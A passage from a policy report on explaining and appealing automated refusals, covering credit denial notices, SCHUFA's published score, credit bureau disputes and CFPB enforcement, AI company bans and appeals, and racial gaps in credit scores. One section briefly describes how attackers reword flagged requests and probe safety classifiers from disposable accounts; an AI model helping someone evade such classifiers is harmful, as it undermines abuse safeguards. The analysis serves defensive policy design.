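The 13% is more worrying for anyone who hopes that reasons will get people approved. Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to suggest realistic changes that would get each person approved within a year. On a simple statistical model, the suggestions worked for 80% of people on average. On the two complex models they worked for only 36% and 27%, even though the companies suggested an average of 62 and 137 changes per person. The most successful approach got 98% approved on one of these models, but it suggested an average of 235 changes, too many for anyone to make. However,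 some of those 3,000 people were far from the cut-off, and people who narrowly failed would need to change less.

A reason for denial can be useful even if it doesn't lead to approval. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) lists three purposes of denial notices: exposing discrimination, revealing false data and showing people how to get a better result. For example, applicants can't make an account older, but they can dispute its age if the lender has recorded it wrongly. Cheon and colleagues found that standard methods often fail at the third purpose because they highlight factors that people can't change, or could change without altering the decision.

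### Telling people what to change

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as owing $2,000 less on credit cards. *Recourse* is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something within their control. Berk Ustun and other computer scientists developed methods that search only for changes a person can make and can show when no such change exists. These methods could give a person much more information than a reason code does, because they identify what to do and how large a change is needed.

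Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that the advice depends on assumptions the applicant never sees. One is that a change in the data corresponds to an action in the world. Someone told to reduce card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, and the new loan could cancel most of the gain. The lender must also decide which change is easiest, such as whether owing $2,000 less is a smaller step than staying another year in the same job. It can't determine that for a particular person from statistics about other borrowers. Another assumption is that the change affects only this decision, although staying in a bad job to please a lender harms other parts of the applicant's life. The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same until the applicant has made the change.

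Even simple rules can lead to advice that is true but useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing although its assets exceed the limit and it already owns a home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explains only that the assets are too high. The family reduces them to below the limit, applies again and is refused because it owns a home.

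Arunkumar V tested seven sets of rules from computer access control and US benefit programmes. In six of them, when several independent reasons for refusal applied, addressing just one was not enough to reverse the refusal in at least 95% of cases. These are shares of all the possible combinations of facts, so they don't show how often real applicants face the problem. When 20 language models explained such refusals, the five strongest cited enough facts to reverse the refusal in 92% to 99% of cases, while small open models did so in 23% to 70%. Telling the models to list every rule that caused the refusal improved the results of every open model that had much room to improve.

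An AI company could easily make the same mistake. An applicant to OpenAI's Daybreak programme needs an eligible plan, a supported region, a successful identity check and a physical security key. Someone told only that they lack a key could buy one and still be refused because of their region. Auditors should therefore check whether a user who acts on a notice would be accepted. In Arunkumar V's tests, AI judges that were asked only whether the reasons were correct approved most of the explanations, including many that would have left the person refused even after they acted on them.

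### What people made of a fully published score

There is much less evidence on how people understand and use denial notices than on the tools. Some has recently come from Germany, where SCHUFA, the credit agency in the *OQ* case, has introduced a score with a public formula. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, so people can look up their data and calculate it themselves. The old score used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal.

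Many people were still confused or angry. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints that advice centres received between March and May. Some people's ratings fell when the new score replaced the old one, although their finances had not changed. A man with more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts scored 695. Moving house can lower the score, and one person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Others asked SCHUFA about their own case and got only a general description of the method.

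These are striking cases that advisers chose to write up, so they can't show how common the problems are. They suggest that someone can check the sum without understanding why a criterion counts. They also illustrate the assumption about a stable model, since people who had learned to do well under the old score had to start again.

Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider the score before switching bank or electricity supplier. If they stay with an expensive supplier to protect their score, they are worse off and no more likely to repay a loan. Disclosure can therefore harm honest people even when nobody cheats.

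### When a response to disclosure is gaming

Researchers in *strategic classification* study decisions as a game between whoever sets a rule and the people it classifies. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), a bank chooses how strict a threshold to set, and applicants supply the information that determines their scores. An applicant who knows the rule will change that information if the benefit of approval outweighs the burden of changing it.

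Suppose a loan is worth $400 to an applicant and each fake point costs $20. Anyone up to 20 points below the threshold can then profitably buy enough points to pass. If the bank expects this, it will raise the threshold by 20 points. An honest applicant who used to pass by five points now has to spend $300 on fake points to get the same loan. Gaming by some applicants can therefore make things worse for the rest, even after the bank has adjusted.

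If applicants earn the extra points by paying off debts, the bank has no reason to raise the threshold, because they have become better borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, count a response as gaming only if it makes someone look more eligible than they are. Real improvement doesn't count, and neither does correcting the decision-maker's mistake. They argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold together:

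1. The factors are imperfect substitutes for what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change improves the measurement without making the person more eligible.

In some theoretical work, publishing an algorithm made its predictions more accurate, even though people could game it easily. Such results depend on the models' assumptions about who is able to adapt, so they show only that keeping an algorithm secret doesn't always make it more accurate.

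Credit scoring has a well-documented case of gaming. American scoring models usually count a card account in favour of anyone authorised to use it, even if they don't have to pay the bill. Regulation B requires lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, and credit records don't show which authorised users are spouses. Credit repair companies exploit this by charging people to be added to a stranger's old, well-kept account. The customer never gets a card and behaves no differently, but inherits the account's history. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher category.

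The applicant in the scorecard example, after learning that their oldest account was too new, could pay to be added to someone else's 20-year-old account. This would meet all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions. But the estimate describes the effect on a person who adds an account, and doesn't show how many people do it or how much less accurate scores have become. The trick also didn't depend on denial notices, since a company that sells it needs to know only that old accounts help.

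It is harder to say whether disclosure has damaged credit scores overall. Lenders have explained refusals for about half a century and still rely on scores, so brief reasons haven't made them useless, but there is no similar market with secret reasons for comparison. SCHUFA's new score could provide a better test, though it will take years. If gaming spreads, people with a score of 700 should start to default more often than people with that score did when it was introduced. Simplifying the score may turn out to do more damage than gaming, if a formula that people can follow predicts less well than one with 250 inputs.

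### Four reasons an AI company could give

Any estimate of how much explaining a refusal helps attackers should count only what they couldn't have found out anyway. A company tells attackers almost nothing new by citing a requirement it already publishes.

| Reason | What an honest user can do | What an abuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Document did not match | Retake the photo, correct the account name or use another document | Confirmation that a forgery failed, and more if the company explains how it knew |
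| Unsupported region | Turn off a VPN, show where they live or stop applying | Little, unless the company reveals how it located them |
| Missing security key | Buy an accepted key | Almost nothing |
| Activity flag | Explain the work, show a client's permission or report a stolen account | A guide to which requests to reword or move to another account |

When a document check fails, honest users get most of the benefit of an explanation from simple messages, such as that the photo was unreadable or the name on the passport differed from the one on the account. A forger would benefit from learning that the typeface was wrong, so the company should not disclose that. If it explains every innocent failure, a forger who gets no explanation will guess that it spotted the forgery, but still won't know what to fix. An attacker with a genuine passport passes the check and learns nothing from these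 messages.

If a company tells users that it refused them because of their region, someone who is travelling or using a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country, may be able to correct the problem at once. Someone who really lives in an unsupported region can stop wasting time on new photos of their passport. An abuser can also use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else, but the rule is public and a VPN is an obvious thing to try, so they learn little from the explanation. They would learn more from being told what evidence the company relied on, such as the country of the payment card, so the company could name the region problem without naming the evidence. A user who disputes it could offer proof of address.

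The security key requirement is the easiest case for full disclosure. A user who has a passkey on their phone, or one of the two TrustKey models OpenAI doesn't accept, may believe they already meet the requirement, and a specific message would save them a long search for the problem. An attacker who buys a key has complied with the rule, so Cofone and Strandburg's fourth condition isn't met. A thief who has taken over someone's account gains nothing from learning that the owner's key is required.

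All four conditions can hold for an activity flag. A classifier is an imperfect guide to intent, and an attacker can reword a request with almost no effort while remaining just as dangerous. An honest penetration tester often can't resolve the problem just by knowing the reason for the flag, because the job will keep requiring the same kind of request, and disguising it would make the tester look more like an attacker.

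The proportion of abusers matters too. In the hypothetical case where a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest users, 16% of the people it flags are abusers. If helping one abuser does 1,000 times the harm of a wrongful refusal, an explanation has to help honest users about 190 times as often as abusers, which few explanations could do. But most abuse is less dangerous. For spam or minor fraud, the harm might be ten times that of a wrongful refusal, and helping honest users twice as often would be enough. A company can't use the risk of a catastrophe to justify withholding explanations in both cases.

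The company can also improve the ratio of honest users to attackers who regain access by letting users answer the flag with evidence that honest people are more likely to have. In the earlier case, 1% of refused users are attackers and the harm is 1,000 to one. Suppose that giving a reason on its own gets 1% of honest users and 5% of attackers past the restriction. The explanation then does far more harm than good. If the company instead gives the date and subject of the flagged requests, keeps the exact trigger secret and restores access only after checking a client's written permission, it might approve 40% of honest users and 2% of attackers, which would make the explanation worth giving. These percentages are invented. Attackers can forge a contract, but an honest tester has a client whom the company can call to confirm the permission.

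Keeping the trigger secret protects less than it seems to, because attackers learn from the blocks themselves. They can send variations of a request from a disposable account and see which ones get through, and Anthropic's apps even label answers from a weaker model. The number of flags that leads to a restriction is harder to discover, since attackers may lose an account with each attempt. A company has good reason to keep that number from users, but it could still show it to an outside auditor. Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different audiences different information in this way. They would also require decision-makers to publish error rates, which nobody can use to evade a classifier, and to justify further secrecy if the errors fall much more heavily on one side. Under that rule, an AI company that refuses many innocent people to stop a few attackers would have to show that the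 harm it fears is large enough to justify doing so.

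## Whether a right to dispute gets errors corrected

A user who knows why they were refused still has to get someone to reconsider the decision. American borrowers have long had a legal right to dispute errors in their credit files, and the bureaus' duty to investigate has barely changed in recent years. Yet the share of complaints that bureaus report resolving in people's favour fell from about a quarter in 2019 to almost nothing in 2021, then recovered, so outcomes must depend heavily on how the bureaus carry out that duty.

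### From a letter to a two-digit code

The most detailed account of the process is in the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. It was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, and most disputes about a debt went through four steps:

1. The person wrote, phoned or filled in an online form, and Equifax reduced the problem to one or two numeric codes. People using the form had to pick from ready-made descriptions that matched less than a quarter of the available codes.
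2. Equifax sent the codes to the lender through e-OSCAR, a system it owns jointly with three other agencies. It attached any documents and sometimes added a short description, which could be garbled.
3. The lender replied with a two-digit code meaning that the entry was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. The lender had no way to explain what it had checked.
4. Equifax updated the file or left it alone, depending on the reply.

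In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the lender's answer "without any review". This is a serious weakness for someone disputing a loan that belongs to another person with the same name, because the lender may find that a person of that name does owe the money and confirm the entry.

A document could settle a dispute, but Equifax accepted only a few types and usually required them to show the full account number. It didn't publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected a document. Contrary to its own policy, its agents never looked at most of the documents people submitted online. After two disputes about the same entry within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any further ones were frivolous unless they included new information. It had no good way to check whether someone was repeating a dispute because the first investigation had failed.

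ProPublica (2026) reported that Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, saw her credit score fall by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed the debt twice with the three credit bureaus, then complained through the CFPB, and all three replied that they had verified it. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter in which the loan's account manager stated that she wasn't responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute hadn't come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January.

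Reading a letter like Sheppard's takes time, and the bureaus have few people to do it. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes covering 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or one every 32 seconds of a 2,000-hour working year, so software must have dealt with most of them. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff, but won't say how many.

### People whose disputes failed

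Disputes can still get errors corrected. Most people who alleged an error in the FTC's 2012 study got a credit report changed, although they had help writing their dispute letters. In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on 121 participants who still had at least one unresolved dispute. By then 37 accepted that the entry was correct, and 84 still thought at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

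These 84 people weren't necessarily right. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) pointed out that the FTC treated unresolved disputes as only potential errors. The 37 who changed their minds also show that a bureau is sometimes right to refuse a correction.

Of the 84 people who still believed their report was wrong, 38 planned to keep disputing it, 42 planned to give up and four were undecided. Those who gave up would no longer appear in the bureaus' records of complaints. A company that counts only active disputes would therefore see its apparent error rate fall as people stopped disputing.

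The corrections that people won mostly lasted. The FTC found two cases, about 1%, in which negative information reappeared after a bureau removed it.

### Complaints sent through the regulator

Someone who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the bureau and requires an answer within 60 days. The bureau then reports whether it gave "relief", which usually means changing the person's credit report. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) found that the share of complaints that ended in relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. These were complaints about errors or failed investigations from people who said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau.

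The fall came mainly from two kinds of form reply. In one, the bureau said it had passed the complaint to its ordinary dispute department, but never told the CFPB the result. In the other, it refused to respond because it suspected a third party had written the complaint. The bureaus were trying to screen out credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. But they also screened out people who had copied sample letters published by the CFPB. For disputes sent by post, Experian looked for similar ink colours and fonts, and TransUnion's staff guide mentioned the size and colour of envelopes.

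The CFPB publicly criticised these practices in January 2022, and the bureaus changed them that year. TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax reported relief in none, but its written replies often described changes it had made.

The CFPB used the change to test the bureaus' defence of their screens. If the screens had removed mostly groundless complaints, the complaints that got through should have succeeded more often before the bureaus relaxed the screens than after. Instead, 14% of the complaints that got a real reply under strict screening led to relief, compared with 56% afterwards. The CFPB compared only replies by employees who worked in both periods, so staff turnover doesn't explain the difference. But the bureaus were also under new pressure from the regulator and may have started treating every complaint more generously. The test therefore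 undermines their defence, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from relaxing the screens.

The CFPB also looked at people who sent an identical complaint to all three bureaus on the same day in July 2022:

| Bureau | Complaints | Bureau reported relief | Wording of the reply suggested relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 8,693 | 53 | 4,415 |
| Experian | 8,454 | 2,441 | 2,327 |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 3,876 | 3,614 |

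Going by the wording, Equifax changed something in about half of these cases and Experian in just over a quarter, although the complaints were the same. When one person reported seven fraudulent accounts, TransUnion deleted four, Experian removed at most one, and Equifax said it had started an investigation. The official categories in the Equifax row are misleading, because a reader who relied on them would have concluded that Equifax almost never corrected anything.

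### What happened when the regulator pulled back

The events of 2025 come close to a natural experiment, in which outside circumstances change for some companies but not others. On January 17, days before President Trump took office, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million and reform its handling of disputes, under an order that would last for years. In February, Trump appointee Russell Vought took over the agency and stopped nearly all its work. According to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*, he later ended, three years early, an order about TransUnion's handling of credit freezes.

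ProPublica compared how often each bureau reported relief before and after the change:

| Bureau | Position under the new leadership | Reported relief |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Bound by an order on handling disputes | No similar fall |
| Experian | Defending a CFPB lawsuit over disputes | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | Settlement talks over disputes had ended | Fell from summer 2025, roughly halving by October |

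The obvious interpretation is that the bureaus corrected fewer errors once they stopped fearing the regulator, except the one still under orders. The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate and blamed mass filings by credit repair companies. Experian said it investigates "all legitimate" complaints but didn't answer questions about its decline. TransUnion said it had begun sending poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, whose results aren't public.

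In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB counted more than five million credit reporting complaints in 2025, up from about 150,000 in 2019. It blamed the increase partly on credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools. A large number of groundless complaints would lower the share of complaints that end in relief, even if a bureau treated every honest one exactly as before.

But groundless complaints would have to increase enormously to explain Experian's figures. Suppose 20 of every 100 complaints lead to relief. If groundless complaints double the total, the rate falls to 10%, which could account for a decline like TransUnion's. To push the rate below 1%, the total would have to grow more than twentyfold. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that complaints of all kinds roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Equifax also faced this surge, but its relief rate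 did not fall similarly.

A more serious alternative explanation is that Experian kept correcting reports but recorded the complaints as "closed with explanation", as Equifax did in 2022. The CFPB says the bureaus were using different definitions of relief, and that the three together reported 2.1 million cases of it in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Experian may also have refused to consider a larger number of complaints. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that Experian's relief had fallen while its "administrative" responses, which return a complaint without addressing it, had risen. In 2025 one bureau, which the CFPB didn't name, made over 90% of the roughly 469,800 returns for suspected fraud.

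Even if Experian did correct fewer errors, the comparison can't prove that the loss of enforcement caused this. It covers only three companies, and the CFPB had chosen Equifax for an order because of its conduct, not at random. The order also doesn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. A simple theory of deterrence doesn't easily explain why Experian had the steepest fall, either. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that the CFPB kept suing Experian over disputes while it dropped six other credit reporting cases.

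The earlier episode makes the comparison more persuasive. Relief rose after the regulator criticised the bureaus in 2022 and fell at two of them after it reduced enforcement in 2025. Enforcement probably had a considerable effect, but no one can say how many errors it corrected.

The CFPB has since made complaining harder. On February 4 it added notices to its complaint form warning people not to complain about a credit report unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit bureau, according to NCLC (2026), the advocacy group where Wu works. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the agency has also proposed cutting its complaints staff by 40% from early 2025 levels. In August it announced that it would stop publishing people's accounts of their problems, which ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) had often used to find stories. These changes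 may reduce the number of groundless complaints, but they will make it harder to tell what happens to valid ones.

### Appeals against Anthropic's bans

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with the January edition.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
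| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the share of users appealing hardly changed, but an appeal was about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, its reviewers may have become better at recognising them, or the company may have reversed one large batch of mistaken bans. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, and some of the appeals decided in 2026 may concern bans from 2025.

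It is tempting to read the last row as an error rate and conclude that Anthropic gets more than 99.6% of its bans right. But a reversal requires the user to appeal and the reviewer to agree, and a mistake at either stage goes uncounted. Two invented scenarios for the first half of 2026 show how much this matters:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users banned | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
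| Share of them who appeal | 70% | 7% |
| Share of their appeals that succeed | 100% | 50% |
| Bans reversed | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Mistaken share of all bans | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Both scenarios fit the published totals if users who deserved their bans filed all the other appeals and lost. The error rate in the second is 20 times that in the first. An appeal rate of 7% among innocent users is plausible, because someone who loses a free account can often open another. Few of the refused applicants in the 1992 credit study even asked to see their report.

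The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of the error rate. People who appeal are probably innocent more often than banned users in general, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The 10.6% success rate would then overestimate the share of all bans that were mistaken, unless reviewers wrongly reject many honest appeals.

Anthropic could make the figures much more useful by separating bans for misuse from bans for other reasons, such as an unsupported location, and by reporting how long appeals take.

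### A second attempt at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI stated on its help page that verification for Daybreak "does not support retries or appeals". By November, OpenAI allowed applicants who failed to try again if they were offered another attempt. Support staff still can't override the decision or give details about the checks behind it.

A retry helps someone whose passport photo was blurred, and it is easy for OpenAI to offer because the same automated check can run again. It helps much less if OpenAI turned the person down for another reason. The security researcher from the forum had already passed the identity check, so a better photo might have made no difference. An appeal would let the researcher present new evidence, such as an employer's letter, to a person who could change the result. The November page no longer explicitly rules out appeals, but it doesn't offer any.

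The newer page directs applicants to an eligibility page that shows the status of their plan, security keys and identity check, so some can now work out why they failed. But an applicant who meets every listed requirement and still fails is no better informed than before.

When OpenAI blocks a clearly defensive request with a safety message, an approved user can contact support with the request ID and a brief description of the task. This lets the user explain what the request was for, which a failed applicant can't do. But on the page, OpenAI doesn't promise a decision by any date or say whether support can clear a flag.

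### What a working appeal would need

An AI company that promised a real review would have to pay for the reviewers. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, or about 2,200 a day. If each took ten minutes and a reviewer worked 1,000 hours in that time, the company would need about 66 people. At TransUnion's 32 seconds per item, it would need four, but they would hardly have time to read the flagged conversations. Adding staff isn't sufficient, though. According to the CFPB, Experian increased its dispute staff from 550 to 730 between 2019 and 2021, while relief collapsed.

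Screening out appeals that look alike, as the bureaus did, would be a particularly bad idea for a company whose customers use its product to write letters, because different people's letters may share enough phrases to trigger the screen. The CFPB demonstrated this problem in its 2023 report with a dispute letter written by ChatGPT. Anthropic's appeal form is inside the banned account, which ties an appeal to a user better than comparing the wording would.

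A deadline matters too, especially for a restriction that lasts only seven days, but a company can meet one by rejecting disputes quickly. By late 2020 the bureaus were closing most complaints within a few days, too soon to have investigated many of them. In 2025, companies missed the CFPB's deadline for only 0.1% of credit reporting complaints, even as the relief Experian reported giving fell almost to zero. A rule for AI companies should also require the reviewer to address the evidence the user sent. The rule could also make a minor restriction end automatically if the company misses the deadline, much as a credit bureau must delete an entry it can't verify.

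The reviewer also needs the authority to reach a different answer. Equifax had that authority but left the decision to lenders, while OpenAI's support staff don't have it. An AI company has one advantage over a credit bureau, because it may hold the flagged conversation itself, while a bureau has to ask the lender what happened. But the company would be judging its own classifier, and a reviewer who defers to the original flag would repeat Equifax's mistake.

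American courts have narrowed the right to dispute errors in credit reports. NCLC's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* objects to rulings that excuse a bureau if a dispute is "legal" in nature or the alleged error isn't "objective and verifiable". These limits would matter even more for AI, because whether a penetration tester's request was innocent, for example, is often a matter of judgement. If legislators copied the credit right without addressing these rulings, an AI company could argue that the most important disputes fall outside it.

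Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to enforce the right. NCLC wants state attorneys general to take over from the CFPB, and 32 of them settled with the bureaus in 2015 over disputes and other problems. Private lawsuits are another option, but Sheppard went to court only after months of failed disputes, and few people would do that over a chatbot account. European social media users can take a suspension to an outside body, although the company doesn't have to follow its decision. The CFPB forwards borrowers' complaints and records the answers, but no regulator does this for an American whose appeal to Anthropic fails.

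## Unequal outcomes in credit scoring and the law on them

A company can correct every mistake that comes up on appeal and still refuse one group of people much more often than another. This pattern appears only when large numbers of decisions are compared by race, sex, age or income, so someone reviewing a single refusal wouldn't notice it. Researchers compared American credit scores this way, using millions of files, and found large gaps between groups. Faults in the scores explain only part of these gaps. Federal credit rules let people challenge a neutral policy because of its effects until the CFPB removed this effects test in July 2026.

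### How much scores differ between groups

Credit files don't record race, and lenders generally may not ask about it except on mortgage applications. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) obtained data on race by matching 301,536 anonymous files from the credit bureau TransUnion to Social Security records. It compared each person's files from June 2003 and December 2004 to see who had fallen seriously behind on a debt in between.

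Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They used VantageScore 4.0, a common commercial score, whereas the Federal Reserve ranked everyone from 1 to 100.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, 2003 | 54.0 | 25.6 | 38.2 | 54.8 |
| Average VantageScore, 2020 | 719 | 621 | 670 | 746 |
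| At least 90 days late on a debt by age 30 | 36% | 73% | 50% | 20% |

Credit scores also differ by family background. People whose parents were in the poorest fifth averaged 630 in 2020, against 740 for those with parents in the richest fifth. But Black people whose parents were richer than 90% of families had about the same average score as white people whose parents were richer than only 25%.

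Differences in income explain only about 15% of the gap in late payments between Black and white people, and income and wealth together explain at most a third, according to Bakker and colleagues. The debts were most often unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills. Where people grew up seems to matter a lot. The researchers compared children who moved at different ages and estimated that childhood surroundings account for more than half of the differences in repayment between hometowns.

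The Federal Reserve also tested whether credit scores are a proxy for race. Its staff built a model the way the industry usually does, choosing the 19 best predictors from 312 items in the files. They then refitted it using data from people of only one race. A factor that predicted default only because it separated Black borrowers from white ones would have lost its weight in the second model, where there were no racial differences to detect. The scores hardly changed, so the factors evidently measured something about repayment itself.

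This is good evidence that scoring models don't work by guessing people's race, but it doesn't show why repayment differs between racial groups. If past discrimination left a family with no savings to cover a lost job, the missed payments that follow are real, and a model would predict them whether it was fitted on data from one race or several.

### Equal scores can still mean unequal mistakes

Both studies found that Black borrowers repaid less reliably than white borrowers with the same score. If scores were biased against Black borrowers in the simplest sense, those borrowers would have repaid more reliably. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people.

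Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson found no such gap among mortgage applicants, who are a more select group. The company behind VantageScore also found none, but it had guessed people's race from their postal codes. Bakker and colleagues repeated that analysis and found that the guessing was the main reason for the different result. A lender that guesses race from postal codes when it audits its own decisions could miss a disparity in the same way.

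A credit score can indicate the same risk of default in every group and still lead a lender to refuse a much larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in another. In a hypothetical example, a lender sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups into a risky band, where 60% default, and a safe band, where 10% do. The lender refuses everyone in the risky band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
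| People who would default | 200 | 500 |
| People in the risky band | 200 | 800 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 80 of 800 | 320 of 500 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 10% | 64% |

The lender treats two people in the same band identically, and they are equally risky. Yet a reliable borrower in group B is more than six times as likely to be refused as one in group A. When groups default at different rates and the score is imperfect, a lender generally can't make a given score indicate the same risk in each group and also refuse the same share of each group's reliable borrowers. Bakker and colleagues found signs of this in the real data, where scores differed between groups even among people who later had the same repayment record.

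People who call credit scores fair and people who call them discriminatory can therefore both be describing the figures correctly. Lenders care about the first measure because it determines their losses, while a refused borrower who would have repaid has more reason to care about the second. A more accurate score would help with both, so it is important to know whether scores are equally accurate for everyone.

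### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

Credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, according to *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021). Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion files on 50 million people, linked to property records and marketing data on income and ethnicity, to measure how well applicants' scores when they applied for a mortgage predicted later default. Their main measure is the chance that the score ranks a borrower who later defaults as riskier than one who doesn't. That chance was 7% to 9% lower for these applicants than for others.

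To estimate how rejected mortgage applicants would have handled the loan, Blattner and Nelson looked at their other debts, such as car loans, after checking that people who default on those also tend to default on mortgages. They also studied what happens just before regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities, when banks lend more freely and approve people they would normally have turned down. The more often these extra borrowers default compared with a bank's other customers, the more informative the bank's usual screening is. By this second method, the random error in scores was about 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

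Noise sounds harmless because it can push a score up as well as down. To see why it matters, suppose that $\mu$ is the average creditworthiness of all applicants and $s$ is one applicant's score. A lender that knows the score is noisy should estimate the applicant's true creditworthiness as

$$\mu + k(s-\mu), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ measures how much applicants really differ and $\sigma_n$ measures the noise. The noisier the score, the smaller $k$ is and the more the lender falls back on the average. If $\sigma_r$ is 1 and $\sigma_n$ is 0.5, then $k$ is 0.8, and the lender takes an applicant who scores two points above average to be 1.6 points better than average. If the noise is 2.2 times as large, $k$ falls to about 0.45 and the same score is worth only 0.9 points. A lender that requires 1.2 points would approve one applicant and refuse the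 other.

This is a simplified version of the model in the paper, where the lender also has information besides the score. Noise pulls applicants towards the average. This hurts good borrowers who can't prove they are creditworthy, but weak applicants may do better than they would with a precise score. In a simulation of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson found that making scores equally precise across groups could shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional minority approvals would go to people who were already worth lending to.

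Neither training separate models for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight in training narrowed the accuracy gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Minority borrowers' credit files were less informative. They more often covered few loans or few years, contained only one type of account, or already included a default. These differences explained about half of the gap. This matters for anyone designing a remedy, because a lender can't use a better formula to make up for information missing from the files.

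A thin credit file can also perpetuate itself. Someone refused a loan because their file is too thin can't use the loan to build a record, so their file is still thin the next time they apply.

### People with no usable record

The extreme case is someone with no score at all. In 2015, the CFPB estimated that 11% of American adults, or almost 26 million people, had no credit record in December 2010. That figure became standard in debates over access to credit, but *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) corrected it to 5.8%, or 13.5 million people.

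The CFPB's original data left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most people with such files moved from the "no record" category to the category for records too sparse or too old to score.

| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
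| Total without a score | 19.3% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

The correction therefore barely changed the number of people lenders couldn't score. It does matter for their rights, because only people with a file, even a sparse one, can ask to see it and dispute what it contains. By 2020, about 32 million adults still had no score.

Kambara and Luce didn't break the corrected figures down by race. Bakker and colleagues found that about 91% of people have a credit file by age 30, with little difference between racial groups or between rich and poor families. If so, missing files explain little of the racial gap in access to credit at that age, and the contents of the files explain much more.

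### Machine learning and online lenders

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning.

"Predictably Unequal? The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets" considers two reasons why machine learning might affect racial groups differently. The first is triangulation, in which a model works out a person's race from combinations of permitted data. The second is flexibility, the ability to find complicated patterns that a simple formula misses, for example that a high card balance matters much more after a recent late payment. Better predictions make some borrowers look safer than before and others riskier. In the paper's model of the credit market, machine learning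 increased the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups, mainly because of its flexibility. Stopping a model from inferring race would therefore have prevented only a small part of the effect.

Automation might still reduce another kind of unfairness, the prejudice of loan officers. The Federal Reserve argued that scoring leaves less room for it and makes lending more consistent. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar claim by comparing online lenders with conventional ones.

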